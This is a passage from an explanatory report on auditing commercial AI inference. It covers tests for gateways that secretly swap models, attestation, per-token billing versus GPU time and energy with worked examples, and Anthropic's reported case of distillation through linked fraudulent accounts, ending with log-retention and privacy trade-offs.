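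The study measured LLMmap's error rate on six endpoints set up for the test, three of which secretly served another model. LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. With a 3% false-alarm rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so error alone is unlikely to explain the eleven that LLMmap flagged.

| Test | Material | Wrongly flagged | Missed |
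|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap (Zhang and colleagues) | Six endpoints of known identity | 3% | 5% |
| Model equality test (Zhang and colleagues) | The same six | 4.67% | 18.67% |
| Repeated choices (Miao and colleagues) | 16 models, 250 requests per audit | 5% intended | Under 0.5% wrong decisions of either kind, for four models |
| Surprise scores (Mei and colleagues) | 26 honest endpoints, 200 requests per audit | At most 6.9% | At most 31% in 13 of 16 settings, with 10% substitution |

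A service could pass LLMmap's test and still perform worse than the official one. LLMmap identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three services, but the model scored about 37% on medical exam questions at each of them, compared with 83.82% at the official service. The cause is unknown.

Lin and colleagues audited ten commercial gateways with 55 questions, asking each five times. Their classifier recognised 97% of the official GPT-5 answers. It recognised only 13% of the answers from one gateway, but at least 92% from each of four others. A buyer therefore can't assume that gateways are generally honest or generally dishonest.

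All these audits use the tester's own requests, and a company might handle other customers' requests differently. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) finds that when the model changes during a conversation, the new model can take on the previous model's apparent identity from the text already there, so a test that works on isolated questions may not work mid-conversation.

Attestation could provide stronger evidence than a statistical test. The provider's signed statement would have to include a hash of the weights its server had loaded, and the server would sign each answer with a key tied to that statement. The user could check the signatures and compare the hash with one the model's developer had published. This would need suitable hardware, cooperation from the developer and a gateway that passed the signatures on. But attestation could trace an answer to a particular chip, which a statistical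 test can't do. Even a perfect test for Qwen3.8-27B would leave 21 endpoints on OpenRouter as possible sources.

### Tokens, GPU time and energy

Companies usually charge for inference by the token, but tokens are a poor measure of compute. Different models divide the same text into different numbers of tokens, and a large model does far more arithmetic per token than a small one. For the 16 models that Miao and colleagues tested, official prices in September 2026 ranged from $0.15 to $20 per million output tokens.

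The same model can also need different amounts of GPU time. If $N$ GPUs take $t$ seconds to write one token for each of $B$ requests in a batch, each token uses

$$g=\frac{N\,t}{B}$$

If GPU time is divided equally among the requests in a batch, a step that takes eight GPUs 25 milliseconds uses 0.002 GPU-seconds per request in a batch of 100, but 0.005 in a batch of 40. Each request's energy use then depends on the chips' power draw and on how the operator divides up the energy used by idle chips and cooling.

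Suppose the law firm's request has 6,000 tokens and provider A writes 400 tokens of the answer before a server fails. The gateway sends the prompt and the unfinished answer to provider B, which writes the other 600 tokens. Both providers run the open model GLM-5.3 and charge its developer's prices of $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. A has batches of 100 and B has batches of 40, as above. Reading a token takes 0.0001 GPU-seconds at A and half that at B. B's chips are newer but draw 1.5 kilowatts, compared with 1 kilowatt for A's.

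| | Provider A | Provider B | Total | Software company's log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens read | 6,000 | 6,400 | 12,400 | 6,000 |
| Tokens written | 400 | 600 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Price | $0.0102 | $0.0116 | $0.0218 | $0.0128 |
| GPU-seconds | 1.4 | 3.3 | 4.7 | Unknown |
| Energy | 1.4 kJ | 5.0 kJ | 6.4 kJ | Unknown |

B processed 9% more tokens than A but used 2.4 times as much GPU time and 3.6 times as much energy. The software company logged one request and each provider logged one, but nothing in the providers' logs shows that their two requests are linked. Adding the providers' input tokens counts most of the prompt twice. That is correct for measuring compute, since both providers processed it, but it would exaggerate how much the law firm asked.

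### Checking the bill

Lin and colleagues calculated what each request should cost from the number of input, cached and output tokens ($n$) and the published price of each ($p$):

$$C=(n_{\mathrm{in}}-n_{\mathrm{cached}})\,p_{\mathrm{in}}+n_{\mathrm{cached}}\,p_{\mathrm{cached}}+n_{\mathrm{out}}\,p_{\mathrm{out}}.$$

For GPT-4o, eight of the ten gateways charged the correct amount for the tokens they reported. The other two overcharged by 7.6% and 62.8%. One of the eight reported 365,097 output tokens, while the official service reported 201,060 for the same questions. That gateway's answers may actually have been longer, perhaps because another model wrote them, but a correct charge for the reported tokens doesn't show that the token count was right.

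Customers can count the tokens in an answer they receive. But many newer models first write a long chain of reasoning, which the provider may hide but still charge for as output. If provider B in the example reported 2,400 hidden tokens, its charge would rise from $0.0116 to $0.0222, and the customer would have no text to check that number against.

Response time offers a rough check. At 25 milliseconds per token, B would need 75 seconds to write 3,000 tokens. If the answer was complete after 40 seconds, B could have written only about 1,600 tokens, and the customer would have grounds to complain. The check works only if the customer knows how fast the provider's hardware is. Cisco lists speeds from about 25 milliseconds per token for Claude Opus 4.6 to about 0.06 milliseconds for a small open model on specialised hardware. A provider's GPU logs would be much better evidence, but customers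 don't normally have access to them.

### Linking accounts to a common user

Inference providers may also need to find out whether many accounts are working for the same organisation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* of secretly using Claude to improve their own models. Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, is common and legitimate, but Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China and said the companies had broken its terms of service.

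According to Anthropic, the three campaigns involved more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, which would hardly stand out at a large provider.

| Company | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | Evidence it cites |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Shared payment methods, identical patterns and coordinated timing; request metadata |
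| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, infrastructure and timing that matched its product plans |

Anthropic also compared network addresses, and in some cases other companies had noticed the same users. Anthropic says the users got access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and also used them for unrelated customers' requests. An account's name, or even its payment details, might therefore have identified only the reseller.

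Anthropic expresses "high confidence" in its conclusions, but it competes with the three companies and did not publish the underlying logs. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's claims as allegations. The evidence linking the accounts seems stronger than the evidence for which company was behind them, because shared payment methods and synchronised requests are hard to explain as coincidence, while a match with a company's product plan could be coincidental.

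If the account is accurate, the case also shows a gap in hardware-based tracking. The GPUs that ran Claude were doing ordinary inference for Anthropic, and a workload classifier would have correctly labelled it as inference. Only the pattern of requests across accounts suggested that the answers were being used to train another company's models. Anthropic didn't give token counts, so the compute used can't be worked out from the number of exchanges.

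### What to keep, and for how long

Logs that help connect accounts also reveal a lot about ordinary users, who ask chatbots about illnesses, legal disputes and their employers' secrets. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* required any tool that records prompts and answers to let its users turn the recording off, partly for privacy.

Leaving the text out of a log removes the most sensitive material but doesn't make the log anonymous. Anthropic says request metadata was enough to trace some of DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers. The same method could identify a journalist or a dissident. Trace identifiers create a smaller risk if they are random, as W3C's *Trace Context Level 3* recommends, because different random identifiers don't show whether two requests are related. But if three companies receive the same identifier, they can combine what they know about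 that request.

The records needed depend on the purpose. Testing which model a gateway serves requires no customer data, because the tester sends its own prompts. Checking a bill requires keeping token counts until the dispute period ends. Linking accounts requires weeks or months of payment details, network addresses and timestamps, and sometimes the prompts themselves. Anthropic, for example, relied partly on repeated wording in prompts.

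Storage costs are unlikely to determine how long providers keep records. A provider that handled a billion requests a day and kept 500 bytes about each would add 500 GB a day, which is little for a large cloud company. A reasonable compromise would be to delete most prompts within weeks, keep the metadata for perhaps a year, and require a court order or similar authority before anyone combines records from different companies. Deleting the prompts would make some slow campaigns harder to prove, because the wording of early requests would be gone by the time anyone became suspicious.
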